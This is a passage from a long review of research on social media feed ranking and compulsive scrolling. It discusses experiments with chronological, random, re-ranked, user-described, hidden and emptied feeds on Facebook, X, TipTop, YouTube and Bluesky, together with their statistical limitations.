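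Cheng and colleagues avoided the word "addiction" because researchers had no agreed criteria for it, and in 2019 neither of the main diagnostic manuals formally defined problematic internet use. Critics say that symptoms borrowed from drug dependence, such as needing ever larger doses, may not apply to technology, and that calling the behaviour an addiction treats something common as an illness. People with problematic internet use often have other psychiatric disorders as well, which could be the underlying problem. Raychoudhury, Meta's head of research, says problematic use is not addiction and cites a poll in which 86% of respondents had stayed up past their bedtime to watch a television show. Baughan and colleagues think dissociation is the more useful idea because it explains how ordinary people can lose track of time even when nothing is wrong with them.

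"Addiction" is a poor term for most of the use described here, because sessions of a minute or two, with mild regret on average, don't resemble dependence. The few per cent of users who report serious harm are harder to classify. Surveys can't show whether they are addicted, since a diagnosis would need a clinician.

The word "addiction" may also affect people's answers. People in Cheng and colleagues' problematic group were 2.1 times as likely to have seen posts about addiction to phones or social media, though people who are already worried may come across more of these posts. Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2022) found in *Mindsets Matter* that people's beliefs about Facebook made more difference to the link between time spent and well-being when people estimated their own time than when the time came from server logs. People's existing beliefs about Facebook may therefore affect how they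 report their use of it.

### Users' theories of how the feed responds

People who use ranked feeds also form ideas, which researchers call folk theories, about why they see what they see. Early studies found that some users didn't know software was choosing their posts. Users in later studies described their feeds as a "dopamine slot machine" or a "runaway train".

In 2024, Milton, Runningen and colleagues collected such theories from 21 people with depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder (*Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, 2026). Participants couldn't reliably connect what they did, how the feed changed and how they felt afterwards, a problem the researchers call entanglement. This was partly because they didn't know which actions would change the feed, and partly because they couldn't tell whether an action had worked. This might happen on X, for example, because its formula counts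 angry and delighted replies alike, so a user who argues with a post in order to reject it may get more posts like it.

When the participants designed their own feeds, they wanted a way to tell the platform what they meant by engaging with a post. They also wanted direct control over what they saw, instead of having to train the feed by trial and error.

Users' folk theories are good evidence of how a feed feels to use, but much weaker evidence of its effects on them. Participants in Chan and colleagues' Reddit experiment rarely mentioned a post's position, even though it had affected their choices. If people don't notice that ranking affected a choice they just made, they are unlikely to know whether ranking kept them scrolling for an hour.

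## Experiments that change how the feed is ranked

Researchers have tested how ranking affects use by giving some users a differently ranked feed and comparing how long they stayed. In the best-known test, academics working with Meta moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election, while others kept the default ranking. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that the change substantially reduced people's time and activity on both platforms. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) gives the reductions in time as 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Some of that time moved to TikTok and YouTube, so people's total scrolling fell by less than their time on the two platforms.

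The chronological feed also showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, people saw less uncivil content, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, untrustworthy content increased because the chronological feed removed Meta's ranking, which normally pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation. Someone who left Facebook sooner might have escaped a habit, or might just have disliked the new mix of posts.

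A chronological feed is a poor baseline unless we know which posts were eligible for it, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. A feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently from one that also included everything from pages and groups. The 20% is therefore the effect of one particular chronological feed in 2020, and another could have done better or worse. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years as a comparison. El Malki and his co-authors report that by November 2021 that group was seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, though the number of posts seen doesn't measure time spent.

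### A feed with no personalisation

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, removed personalisation altogether on "TipTop", a pseudonym for an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. People there rarely follow one another, so a feed of followed accounts would make little sense. They mostly look at greetings and religious posts, which many forward on WhatsApp.

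TipTop's usual software describes each user's tastes with a list of numbers, which it learns from past engagement, and ranks posts by how well they match those tastes. For a random 1% of users, the experiment replaced the numbers with random ones close to the average user's, so they got roughly the average user's feed. Another 3% kept the normal ranking as a control group. The experiment ran from February to December 2023, and the analysis covers 231,814 Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022.

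In the first month, the control group averaged nearly seven hours on the platform, according to its logs. The group with the random feed spent 35% less time there (about two and a half hours less), logged in less often, and was more likely to leave the platform. Yet that group viewed only 14% fewer posts (about 212 instead of 247). People with the random feed therefore seem to have spent less time on each post, perhaps because they skipped more of them.

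Users had agreed to such tests when they accepted the platform's terms, but they didn't know this one was happening. So they couldn't have changed their behaviour to suit a researcher, as volunteers in the Facebook and Instagram experiment might have done. Kalra also surveyed more than 8,000 of them about what they did elsewhere, and those who had cut back most on TipTop said they were spending more time on other platforms.

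### Turning ranking on as well as off

By 2023, X users could choose between a ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. This let Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users from a survey panel to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could study switches in both directions.

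Turning ranking on increased use of X. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who didn't switch. A combined index of engagement was 0.14 standard deviations higher for those who switched (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). Turning ranking off had a much smaller effect. Among people who had started on the ranked feed, the index was 0.06 standard deviations lower for those who switched to the chronological feed, a difference that could be due to chance.

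The X result is weaker evidence against the Facebook result than it looks. Gauthier and colleagues relied on participants' own estimates of their use of X, and someone who had cut back by a tenth might well have answered "about the same". About 15% of participants also said they hadn't used their assigned feed most of the time, which would shrink any measured effect.

There may also be a real difference between the effects of turning ranking on and turning it off. People who switched to the ranked feed began following accounts it showed them, particularly conservative activists. People who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, so it probably still had some influence on what they saw in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues offer this as an explanation of their political results, but it could also apply to time. The two groups also differed from the start, because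 anyone who began on the chronological feed had actively chosen it.

Some participants had already chosen the chronological feed before the experiment. When the researchers paid some of them to turn ranking back on, they used X more. This is what we'd expect if they had originally turned ranking off to limit their use. They could equally have turned it off because they preferred news to entertainment, since they were more likely than other participants to use X for hard news, and the ranked feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often. Neither turning ranking on nor turning it off had a significant effect on well-being.

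All of these experiments changed the feed for some people but not for most others, so they can't show what would happen if a whole platform switched. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated such a switch with a model fitted to Italian political Twitter between 2018 and 2022. In the simulation, giving everyone a chronological feed modestly reduced retweets per user and spread people's attention over more accounts. The model keeps politicians' and news outlets' posts the same, so it leaves out any change in what they would write if the feed no longer rewarded engagement.

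### More control or a worse product

When people spend less time on a chronological or random feed, they may have regained some control because ranking no longer keeps them scrolling after they've had enough. Alternatively, the feed may have become worse at showing them posts they want.

As in the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, time spent on the feed can't by itself separate the two. Suppose a chronological feed cuts the 14-item sessions in the earlier example by about a fifth, to 11 items. Each wanted item is again worth 0.8, each overrun item is worth nothing, and the time each item takes is worth 0.5.

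| Feed | Wanted items | Overrun | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 10 | 4 | 14 | +1.0 |
| Chronological, if it is less tempting | 10 | 1 | 11 | +2.5 |
| Chronological, if it is less interesting | 7 | 4 | 11 | +0.1 |

The platform's logs would look the same in the last two cases, even though the user gains a lot in one and loses nearly everything in the other. A real change to the feed could easily have some of both effects.

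Kalra favours the second explanation and takes the fall in time as a sign that users value personalisation. Part of the evidence comes from dividing users into five groups by how much of their earlier feed was "toxic", meaning that a Google tool rated the posts as abusive or likely to drive people out of a discussion. The group that had seen the most toxic content cut back the most, viewing 23% fewer posts on the random feed. Their tastes were unusual, so they would have had the most trouble finding what they liked.

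But a temptation account predicts this too. If abusive posts are especially hard to stop looking at, the random feed would have removed the most temptation for people who had been getting a lot of them. Kalra cites research suggesting that such content may make social media more addictive. The group that had seen the fewest toxic posts is also a problem for the idea that people leave when a feed doesn't match their tastes. The random feed gave them about 13 toxic posts in a month instead of 10, yet they viewed as many posts as before.

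Kalra's formal model can't show which explanation is right, because it assumes that people view the number of posts that is best for them. In the model, a user who views fewer posts after a change of feed therefore can't be better off. This assumption may be reasonable for studying how hateful posts spread, which was Kalra's purpose, but it rules out self-control problems.

Displacement doesn't settle the question either. Someone who leaves Instagram for TikTok evidently still wanted to watch something, which suggests that Instagram had become a worse place to find it. But someone who scrolls out of habit might also move to an app that still satisfies it. To tell these people apart, researchers would have had to ask what they intended. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction, but many things besides a feed affect that. The question about intended time that Ahmed and his co-authors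 used would have been more useful and added only a few seconds to each survey.

### Asking people which posts they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about the posts in their feeds without changing the feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that each person's ranked feed would have shown, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

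Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, however, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets also expressed much more anger, and they made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier.

So on the whole, Twitter's ranking wasn't filling people's feeds with things they rejected. It also wasn't much better than a chronological feed at finding what people said they wanted, even though the company's own experiments showed that it kept them on the platform longer. That makes the "worse product" explanation less convincing for Twitter than it is for TipTop, given Kalra's results. Unlike a random feed, which ignores everything the platform knows about a person, a chronological feed still reflects the person's own choice of accounts.

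An important limitation of the audit is that Milli and colleagues looked only at the first ten tweets, and people who scroll for too long usually scroll far past the tenth. Someone might sincerely want every tweet in the sample and still regret reading the next fifty. The researchers also asked participants about kinds of tweet, not how many they would like to see in an evening. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%).

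Milli and colleagues then simulated feeds based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. Partisanship fell mostly because they contained fewer tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences therefore doesn't guarantee a fairer feed. Nobody used these feeds, so the simulation can't show whether they would change how much time people spend on Twitter.

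### Re-ranking for other goals

A platform can also keep ranking posts but rank them for something other than engagement. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ways of doing this on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their main aim was to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. They analysed 9,386 American desktop users who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. The extension intercepted the posts that each platform sent and changed them before the user saw them:

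- One version moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and curiosity.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that an AI model predicted both sides would value.
- The last added news from credible sources.

The extension checked every minute whether one of the sites was the active page. Averaged over the five versions, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The net change was about 15 seconds less a day. The paper's subtitle refers to reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", which is fair for the total but less so for Facebook. Hostility between the parties fell slightly, by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

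Given the increase on X, the platform's own ranking evidently wasn't keeping people there for as long as possible, at least on desktop computers. The posts that people saw must have mattered too, because the version that chose posts for both sides reduced time on X. The Decoder describes another browser-extension experiment on X in which people whose feeds contained less hostile political content spent a little less time there and gave fewer likes. The two experiments' results are not fully consistent, and neither is a sound basis for predicting how a calmer feed would affect scrolling.

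People's reports of their experience on social media got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, while the time they spent stayed roughly steady. The versions that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts the user didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have displaced ones people valued. Well-being didn't change.

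The extension had no effect on phones, where most social media use happens, and its logs would have missed any use that moved there.

### Feeds built from what users say they want

If engagement is a poor guide to what people want on reflection, one alternative is to let them describe the feed they'd like. Language models have made this much easier, because people can describe it in ordinary sentences instead of setting up filters. Most of the tests so far have been run on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds.

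People find it hard to describe a good feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to write down what they wanted in a feed. An AI interviewer then asked some of them what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what kinds of posts would spoil it. The others got similar instructions and revised their descriptions alone. The researchers' software used each description to select and rank real Bluesky posts. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on their revised description and 29% preferred the one based on their first. People who had revised alone were split almost evenly.

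Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not realise until prompted that they can't stand sarcasm. So when a feed is ranked by stated preferences, a person's first answer may be as poor a guide as a click. But the comparison was between two feeds that people had described themselves, so it doesn't show that they would prefer either to an engagement-based feed, or that they'd stop scrolling sooner.

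Bonsai, the system that El Malki and colleagues built for Bluesky, lets people use such feeds in everyday life. The user describes a purpose, and a language model proposes sources and rules for which posts to include or leave out. The software then collects posts, scores them against the rules and orders them by a mix of relevance, recency and popularity that the user sets. The user can inspect and edit every step.

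Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks and gave interviews. They found new things to read, filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, and felt more in control. Building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others struggled with. Their comments suggested combining such feeds with engagement-based ones. Bluesky users who volunteer to design a feed are probably more patient with this work than most people, so the effort is likely to be a bigger obstacle for others.

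Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried to reduce that effort on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users of their browser extension name something they want to see more of or avoid. While they scroll, the extension sometimes prompts them to say whether a video fits, and it suggests new preferences based on their behaviour. For example, someone who watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one may get a suggestion to avoid such clips. The extension inserts and removes videos directly. It also imitates the behaviour of a person with the stated preferences, so that YouTube's software recommends different videos.

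The researchers compared Compass with a simpler version in which people had to remember to update their preferences and start the realignment themselves. Fifteen people each used one of the two versions for ten days.

| Measure | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

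The 0.14 presumably represents one change among seven people. Some of them forgot the tool was there, a familiar problem with settings outside the feed. Participants with Compass said they browsed more intentionally, and the prompts didn't make the extension noticeably harder to use.

With seven or eight people in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference in how often people changed their preferences is too large to dismiss. Compass also both asked people questions and changed which videos they saw, and the questions alone may have worked as reminders. A feed with a larger share of wanted videos doesn't necessarily shorten sessions. Someone who used to give up on a dull feed after ten minutes might watch a better one for twenty, and only that person could say whether the extra ten minutes were a problem.

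## Experiments that hide or empty the feed

Researchers can remove a Facebook feed, rather than re-order it, in two main ways. Browser software can hide the feed, so the home page shows no posts but messages, groups and profiles still work. Or a user can unfollow every friend, page and group, which leaves little in the feed. Hiding works only in a browser that has the software, while unfollowing changes the account, so it also shrinks the feed on the user's phone.

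People were hiding the feed before anyone had tested whether it helped. Of the 50 Facebook extensions that Lyngs and colleagues found in the Chrome store in February 2018, 36 let users remove or alter something distracting, and 27 of those hid the feed.

### The Oxford experiment

Lyngs and colleagues compared removing the feed with showing goal reminders. The reminders came from a version of Focusbook, the most widely used of the extensions that did something other than remove or block. When a student in the reminder group opened Facebook, a prompt asked why. One to three minutes later, a banner repeated the answer and slowly grew to fill more of the screen until the student pressed "snooze". A second group had no feed, and the control group had a white background. The changes lasted for the middle two weeks of the six-week study.

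Fifty-eight students took part, but the analysis covers fewer. The changes did not work properly for eight, one deactivated his account, and two deleted the logging software along with their records. The thesis version, *A Controlled Study of Interventions for Self-Control on Facebook*, reports usable logs from 15 students with reminders, 14 without a feed and 17 controls. The table compares the middle two weeks with the first two.

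| Logged on laptops | Goal reminders | Feed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per day | 27 min 14 s → 15 min 5 s | No significant change |
| Median visits per day | 29.4 → 10.6 | No significant change |
| Average length of a visit | 1 min 25 s → 1 min 15 s (not quite significant) | 1 min 12 s → 56 s |
| Scrolling | Down 42% | Down 73% |
| Median number of likes | No significant change | 16 → 7 |

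The experiment doesn't show that reminders save more time than hiding the feed. The researchers tested each group against its own first fortnight, and a significant fall in one group and a non-significant change in another don't establish that the two groups differed. The students without a feed made roughly as many visits as before, but the visits were about a fifth shorter, so they probably spent about a fifth less time on Facebook too. Fourteen people are too few to tell a fall of that size from chance, especially when daily use across the study ranged from four minutes to almost three hours.

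The number of tests is another reason for caution. Researchers usually call a result significant if it would turn up less than 5% of the time when the measure had no effect, so running enough tests will produce some significant results by luck. Lyngs and colleagues didn't correct for this and describe the study as exploratory. A strict correction would divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% for the ten comparisons in the table. The falls in scrolling and liking among students without a feed would still be significant, with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, but the falls in time and visits among students with reminders would not, with probabilities of about 1% each.

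The firmest result, that people scroll less when the feed is gone, is unsurprising. Lyngs and colleagues reply that students could still scroll on every page except the home page, and that users often want to spend less time on the site anyway.

The interviews are more informative about self-control. Students in both groups said the changes helped them stick to what they had come to do. Students with reminders described catching themselves while scrolling, and one said the reminder "sort of snaps you out of that trance". Students without a feed tended not to start scrolling. One of them found nothing on the page, had to think about what they had wanted to do, and then contacted the person they had in mind. If a student opens Facebook to message a friend, hiding the feed removes the distracting photograph, while a reminder helps the student remember the friend.

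The surveys were less encouraging. Students in both intervention groups were divided on whether the changes had made them feel more or less in control. Scores on a questionnaire about overuse fell about as much in the control group as in the other two. The control group's white background is unlikely to have caused this, but taking part in a study about Facebook distraction may have been enough to make students reflect on their use. Still, no one in the control group talked about staying on task or avoiding unintended use.

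### Annoyance and the other device

The reminders annoyed many students because the software didn't distinguish purposeful visits from aimless ones. A student who used Facebook only for messages had to explain every visit, and some students typed nonsense into the box. Others said they used Facebook less because the prompts irritated or stressed them, so some of the 12-minute fall in median time may have come from the site becoming unpleasant to use rather than from better self-control.

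Students without a feed were more worried about missing something. One said that much of their contact with people on Facebook began with something they saw in the feed.

Students in both groups could get around these problems by using Facebook on their phones. Asked whether the changes had affected how they used Facebook on their phone compared with their laptop, 86% of students with reminders said yes, as did 57% of those without a feed and 6% of the controls. Students with reminders, whose logged time fell most, therefore seem to have been the most likely to switch to their phones. The laptop logs didn't record phone use, so we can't tell how much of that drop was time saved.

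They didn't describe using the phone as a failure, though. Opening another browser tab while working took no thought, whereas getting out a phone was a decision. One student liked still having the feed without "being sucked into it on two platforms". If that is typical, moving the feed to a less convenient device might help people even if they spend as much time on it overall.

A few students talked about rebelling. One got so used to dismissing the reminders that they sometimes stayed on Facebook "out of spite", but thought they would have reacted differently if they had written the messages themselves. Another, who had lost the feed, said restrictions make most people want to rebel. These remarks suggest reactance, the urge to resist a restriction because it feels imposed, but neither group as a whole used Facebook more on their laptops.

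Some effects continued after Facebook returned to normal. Students who had received reminders made a median of 9.8 visits a day in the last two weeks, compared with 29.4 in the first two, and some said they still asked themselves why they were opening the site. Students who had gone without a feed reported less passive browsing than at the start, and one found the feed less interesting when it came back. The only lasting change in the logs was in the number of visits, and two weeks is a short time to look for a new habit.

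### Whether hiding the feed would help more people

Lyngs and colleagues expect hiding the feed to be "more generally effective" than reminders, even though logged time fell more among students with reminders. A reminder brings a goal to mind, but the person still has to act on it, and their willingness to do so varies with mood. Some students said they drifted to Facebook when bored or unmotivated, which is probably when a reminder of an unfinished essay is least persuasive. With the feed hidden, they don't have to make that effort each time. The researchers also cite evidence that people with good self-control tend to rely on habits and on avoiding temptation, so they have less need to resist it in the moment.

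Lyngs and colleagues think people can know they ought to stop and still carry on. They therefore predict that reminders will help least when the feed is very attention-grabbing or the person finds distractions hard to resist. The model by Kleinberg and his co-authors predicts nearly the opposite, that reminders shorten sessions most when the feed is very moreish, because the reflective side always prevails once it has a chance to take over.

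The Oxford experiment can't decide between the two accounts, because it had 15 people in the reminder group and didn't measure how tempting each person's feed was, though the second account will seem plausible to anyone who has read a "time for a break" message and kept scrolling. According to the thesis chapter, reminders may also appeal just as much to people who are less impulsive, or who mind missing out more than they mind occasionally getting distracted. People can also use both, as with Todobook, an extension that replaces the feed with the user's to-do list.

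More than half of the students said the feed didn't give them what they wanted, and they had many ideas for changing it. One wanted to see at most ten posts an hour, and only text posts while working. Another, who had spent two weeks without a feed, suggested that it start blank and let users opt in to the people they wanted to see.

### Unfollowing everyone

In *Starving the Newsfeed for Social Media Detox*, Purohit, Bergram and colleagues (2023) tested a browser extension that unfollows all of a user's Facebook friends, pages and groups, one by one. People stay friends and can still visit each other's profiles, but their posts no longer appear in the feed. Unfollowing by hand is tedious because users follow more than 300 friends, pages and groups on average. In June 2021 the researchers recruited American Facebook users through a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to use Facebook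 in both the Chrome browser and the iPhone app, because the researchers could log time in both.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In the strict group, the extension also unfollowed anything people tried to refollow. In the self-regulated group, people could refollow anyone. In the control group, the extension only logged time. The unfollowing period began after a week of ordinary use and lasted two weeks. Because the unfollowing could take days to finish, the researchers compared only the last week with the first.

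| | Control | Strict | Refollowing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the final sample | 42 | 49 | 47 |
| Median change in time on Facebook | −6% | −70% | −45% |
| Estimated effect compared with the control group | | −64% | −40% |
| Median fall in accounts followed | 0% | 83% | 77% |
| People with negative comments | 23% | 56% | 21% |

The estimated effects come from a regression on what the researchers call log changes. For each person, they divided the time spent on Facebook in the last week by the time in the first and took the natural logarithm of the ratio. Someone who halves their use scores −0.69, whether they go from four hours to two or from ten minutes to five. Someone who doubles it scores +0.69, so the two cancel out. The researchers used proportions because people's daily use at the start ranged from about seven seconds to almost four and a half hours. If they had averaged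 the changes in minutes, a few very heavy users could have determined the result.

The regression compared each group's average score with the control group's. The strict group's average was 1.018 lower. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of −1.018 turns this back into a proportion, 0.36, so people in the strict group spent about 36% as much time on Facebook as they would have if they had changed like the control group, a fall of 64%. The other group's average was 0.516 lower, which gives 0.60, a fall of 40%.

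These figures describe the typical person's proportional change. We can't use them to work out how much total time on Facebook fell, because a person who went from two minutes a day to 20 seconds affects the average more than one who went from two hours to one. The figures are also imprecise, with plausible falls of 44% to 77% for the strict group and 7% to 62% for the group that could refollow. Purohit and colleagues call the evidence for an effect in the second group only suggestive.

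### Who was left in the sample

Of the 327 people who enrolled in the experiment, 296 installed the extension, 256 completed the final survey and 138 supplied usable data from their phones. The biggest drop came at the last step, when people had to upload a file from their iPhone. Many probably found this a nuisance regardless of how the experiment had changed their feed.

The three groups shrank by similar amounts and still looked alike on age, gender and initial use. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out bias, because the groups might still look alike if people left them for different reasons, such as hating the empty feed in the strict group and being bored by the study in the control group. The researchers had also warned everyone before they enrolled that all their contacts might be unfollowed, which must have put off some of the people who would have minded most.

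The strict feed wasn't empty either. The extension hadn't always finished, and Facebook still showed advertisements. Among people with available records, the number of accounts followed fell by an average of 62% in the strict group and 65% in the other. So the strict group apparently cut its time by more without following fewer accounts. One possible reason is that people who could refollow kept the friends and pages they cared about, and kept visiting Facebook to see them. The researchers couldn't check, because their data didn't show whom people had refollowed, and the records of accounts followed were missing for 19 people in the strict group and 24 in the other.

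### Complaints and relief

At the end of the study, people described the best and worst things about the extension. Two researchers coded the answers and agreed on 96% of them. In the strict group, 56% wrote something negative, compared with 21% of those who could refollow.

Some of the complaints were serious. One person missed a friend's memorial service after not seeing the posts about her death. Another was trying to sell things in Facebook groups and had to look for replies by hand. Others worried that their friends would feel ignored. But people in the strict group were also more likely than the others to say they had become more aware of their habits, and one said that two weeks without a feed had convinced them they didn't need Facebook.

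The people who could refollow complained no more than the control group. Several liked choosing whom to see again, and one realized there were a lot of people they didn't much care to follow. Facebook already lets users unfollow people, so in principle anyone could do this, but the extension had users start by following no one instead of everyone.

The extension left the control group's feeds unchanged, yet 23% of that group wrote something negative, including complaints that the feed had become boring and that they felt anxious about missing out. One person in the group praised "the mental clarity it provides". Since these people reported effects of a change that never happened, comments from the other two groups must also partly reflect what people expected. The difference between 56% and 23% is therefore more trustworthy than any single comment.

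### Compulsive users

Before the unfollowing began, participants filled in a questionnaire about compulsive use, meaning an inability to control how often or how long they used Facebook. Those with higher scores spent more time on Facebook, though differences in time accounted for only about 15% of the differences in scores. Purohit and colleagues expected unfollowing to affect high scorers less, because strong habits are hard to break and the usual cues, such as the icon on the phone, were still in place.

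The researchers found no significant difference between more and less compulsive users, and they conclude that emptying the feed can work for compulsive users too. They may well be right, but the experiment was too small to show that both groups respond equally. Taken at face value, the estimates for the strict group imply a fall of about 52% for someone whose compulsive-use score was one standard deviation above average and 71% for someone one standard deviation below. The researchers had predicted this pattern, but it could easily be due to chance, and so could the lack of a significant difference.

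The result is better evidence against the stronger claim that an empty feed does nothing for the people who most need help. A fall of around half would be a large effect, and we would expect something like it from Lyngs and colleagues' argument for removing temptation.

### Why the two experiments disagree about time

Hiding the feed had no significant effect on daily time in the Oxford experiment, while unfollowing everyone in the American experiment cut it by nearly two-thirds. The results differ partly because the Oxford result is imprecise. A fall of a fifth among 14 students would be hard to detect, and it would be compatible with a much larger true effect or with none.

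The difference in which devices were logged doesn't, on its own, explain why use fell more among the American participants than among the students. One experiment logged the students' laptops, and the other logged the Americans' use of a browser and a phone app. Students who missed the feed could look at it on their phones, which would make the fall on their laptops look bigger than the fall in their total use. The Americans had fewer ways to use Facebook without being logged, so this difference alone should have made their fall look smaller than the students'.

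A more likely explanation is that people do different things on the two devices. The students visited Facebook briefly from their laptops, often while working, and kept coming back for messages, groups and events. One said they still spent a lot of time on Facebook without the feed but used it to message people. On a phone, people probably spend more of their time scrolling the feed, so emptying it removes more of what they were doing.

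Unfollowing also changed more than hiding did. Some participants said they got fewer notifications, which would have given them fewer reasons to open the app. Unfollowing also left the feed nearly as empty on the phone as on the computer, so people who checked out of habit found little on either. The students still had the feed on their phones, so their habit of checking could continue.

Lyngs and colleagues recruited students who felt that Facebook often distracted them, while Purohit and colleagues recruited users from a general research panel. The American researchers didn't log other apps, so some of the time people saved on Facebook may have gone to Instagram or TikTok.

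Neither experiment included a question about how long people had meant to stay, so a fall in time could again mean either more control or a worse product. Time fell by about 40% in the group that could refollow, yet its members complained no more than people whose feeds hadn't changed. This suggests that many users could lose a good part of an ordinary Facebook feed without minding much. The strict group saved more time, but its members seem to have lost posts they wanted.

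### Taking out only some posts

Hiding part of the feed can increase the time people spend on it. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension. One version hid 82% of the ads, which increased time on Facebook by 6%. People come to the feed for their friends and groups and put up with the ads, so removing the ads makes the feed slightly more attractive.

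In the unfollowing experiment, posts from friends, pages and groups disappeared while the ads stayed, so ads must have made up more of what was left. If removing most ads adds only 6% to people's time, the larger share of ads probably explains little of the 64% fall, and the missing posts explain more.

Unfollowing may work less well today. In 2021, a Facebook feed consisted largely of posts from accounts the user followed, and ads. Purohit and colleagues note later reports that Facebook planned to compete with TikTok by showing more posts from accounts that users have no connection with, which unfollowing can't remove. On a platform that replaces the missing posts with recommendations, a person who unfollowed everyone might see more posts from strangers, the kind that people in Guo and colleagues' study regretted most.

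### Smaller feeds on Twitter and YouTube

A less drastic option is to leave people a feed that they can finish or switch off. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Chirp, their Android app for Twitter. They first surveyed 129 Twitter users about what made them feel in or out of control, and the order of the feed was the most common complaint. They then built four changes inside the app:

- Users could make lists of accounts by subject, which Chirp put forward in place of the main feed.
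- A marker told them "You're all caught up" when they reached tweets they had already seen.
- A filter hid replies, retweets or original tweets.
- A blocker removed recommended tweets.

Chirp also had two outside controls, a page of usage statistics and a message that appeared after 20 minutes and suggested leaving. The analysis covers 31 people who each used four versions of Chirp for a week at a time, in varying order. One version had the inside changes, one the outside controls, one both and one neither. The app occasionally prompted them to rate how much in control they felt, from 1 to 5.

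The changes inside the app raised people's sense of control by a small but significant amount, but the controls outside it didn't. Total time was about the same in all four versions, though the marker reduced the time people spent on tweets they had already seen. In interviews, some people said the lists had cut their use because there was less to read, and others said they had used the app more. Both groups tended to like the lists because they spent less time searching through things they didn't care about.

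Only six of the 31 participants had wanted to use Twitter less, so the unchanged total was not a failure. Nineteen wanted to use it as much as before, and six wanted to use it more. The Oxford students, by contrast, had joined a study because Facebook distracted them.

The comparison was also uneven, with four inside changes and only two outside controls. Participants used Chirp for an average of 13 minutes a day, so many of them can't have seen the 20-minute message often. Most who saw it found it a nuisance, though several thought it would be good for other people with less self-control. The recommended tweets that Chirp blocked came from trending hashtags and weren't personalised, which probably made them easier to give up than Twitter's personalised ones.

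*SwitchTube* applied a similar approach to YouTube. One version of the app opened with recommendations on the home page, another opened with a search box, and a third let people switch between the two. Forty-six American users spent a week with each. When they could switch, they felt a greater sense of agency, were more satisfied, and felt their use fitted their goals better. Many liked to search for what they had come for before browsing, instead of seeing a page of tempting videos straight away.

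A switch might not work as a commitment device, since anyone who felt tempted could turn the recommendations back on. But most people who want to change how they use YouTube may not need a strict one. In the researchers' survey of 606 users, about half were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. Only about a third of their goals were to watch less, while about half were to watch different things, such as more educational videos and less comedy. A drop in total viewing time would not show whether people had met that second kind of goal.

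### One finite feed for several platforms

Emptying one feed may just send people to another. In *OneSight*, Li, Jacobsen and colleagues surveyed 527 people in Britain, and 51% said they switched between social media apps without thinking about it. The researchers then tried to deal with this by combining six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, in a single app. The app showed posts from accounts the user had subscribed to, and it locked once there was nothing new left for the day.

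Thirty people tried it. In the first week they had the combined feed, and daily use averaged about 2.5 hours. In the second they could also set time limits, and the average was about 2 hours. In the third they went back to their usual apps, and it was about 3 hours.

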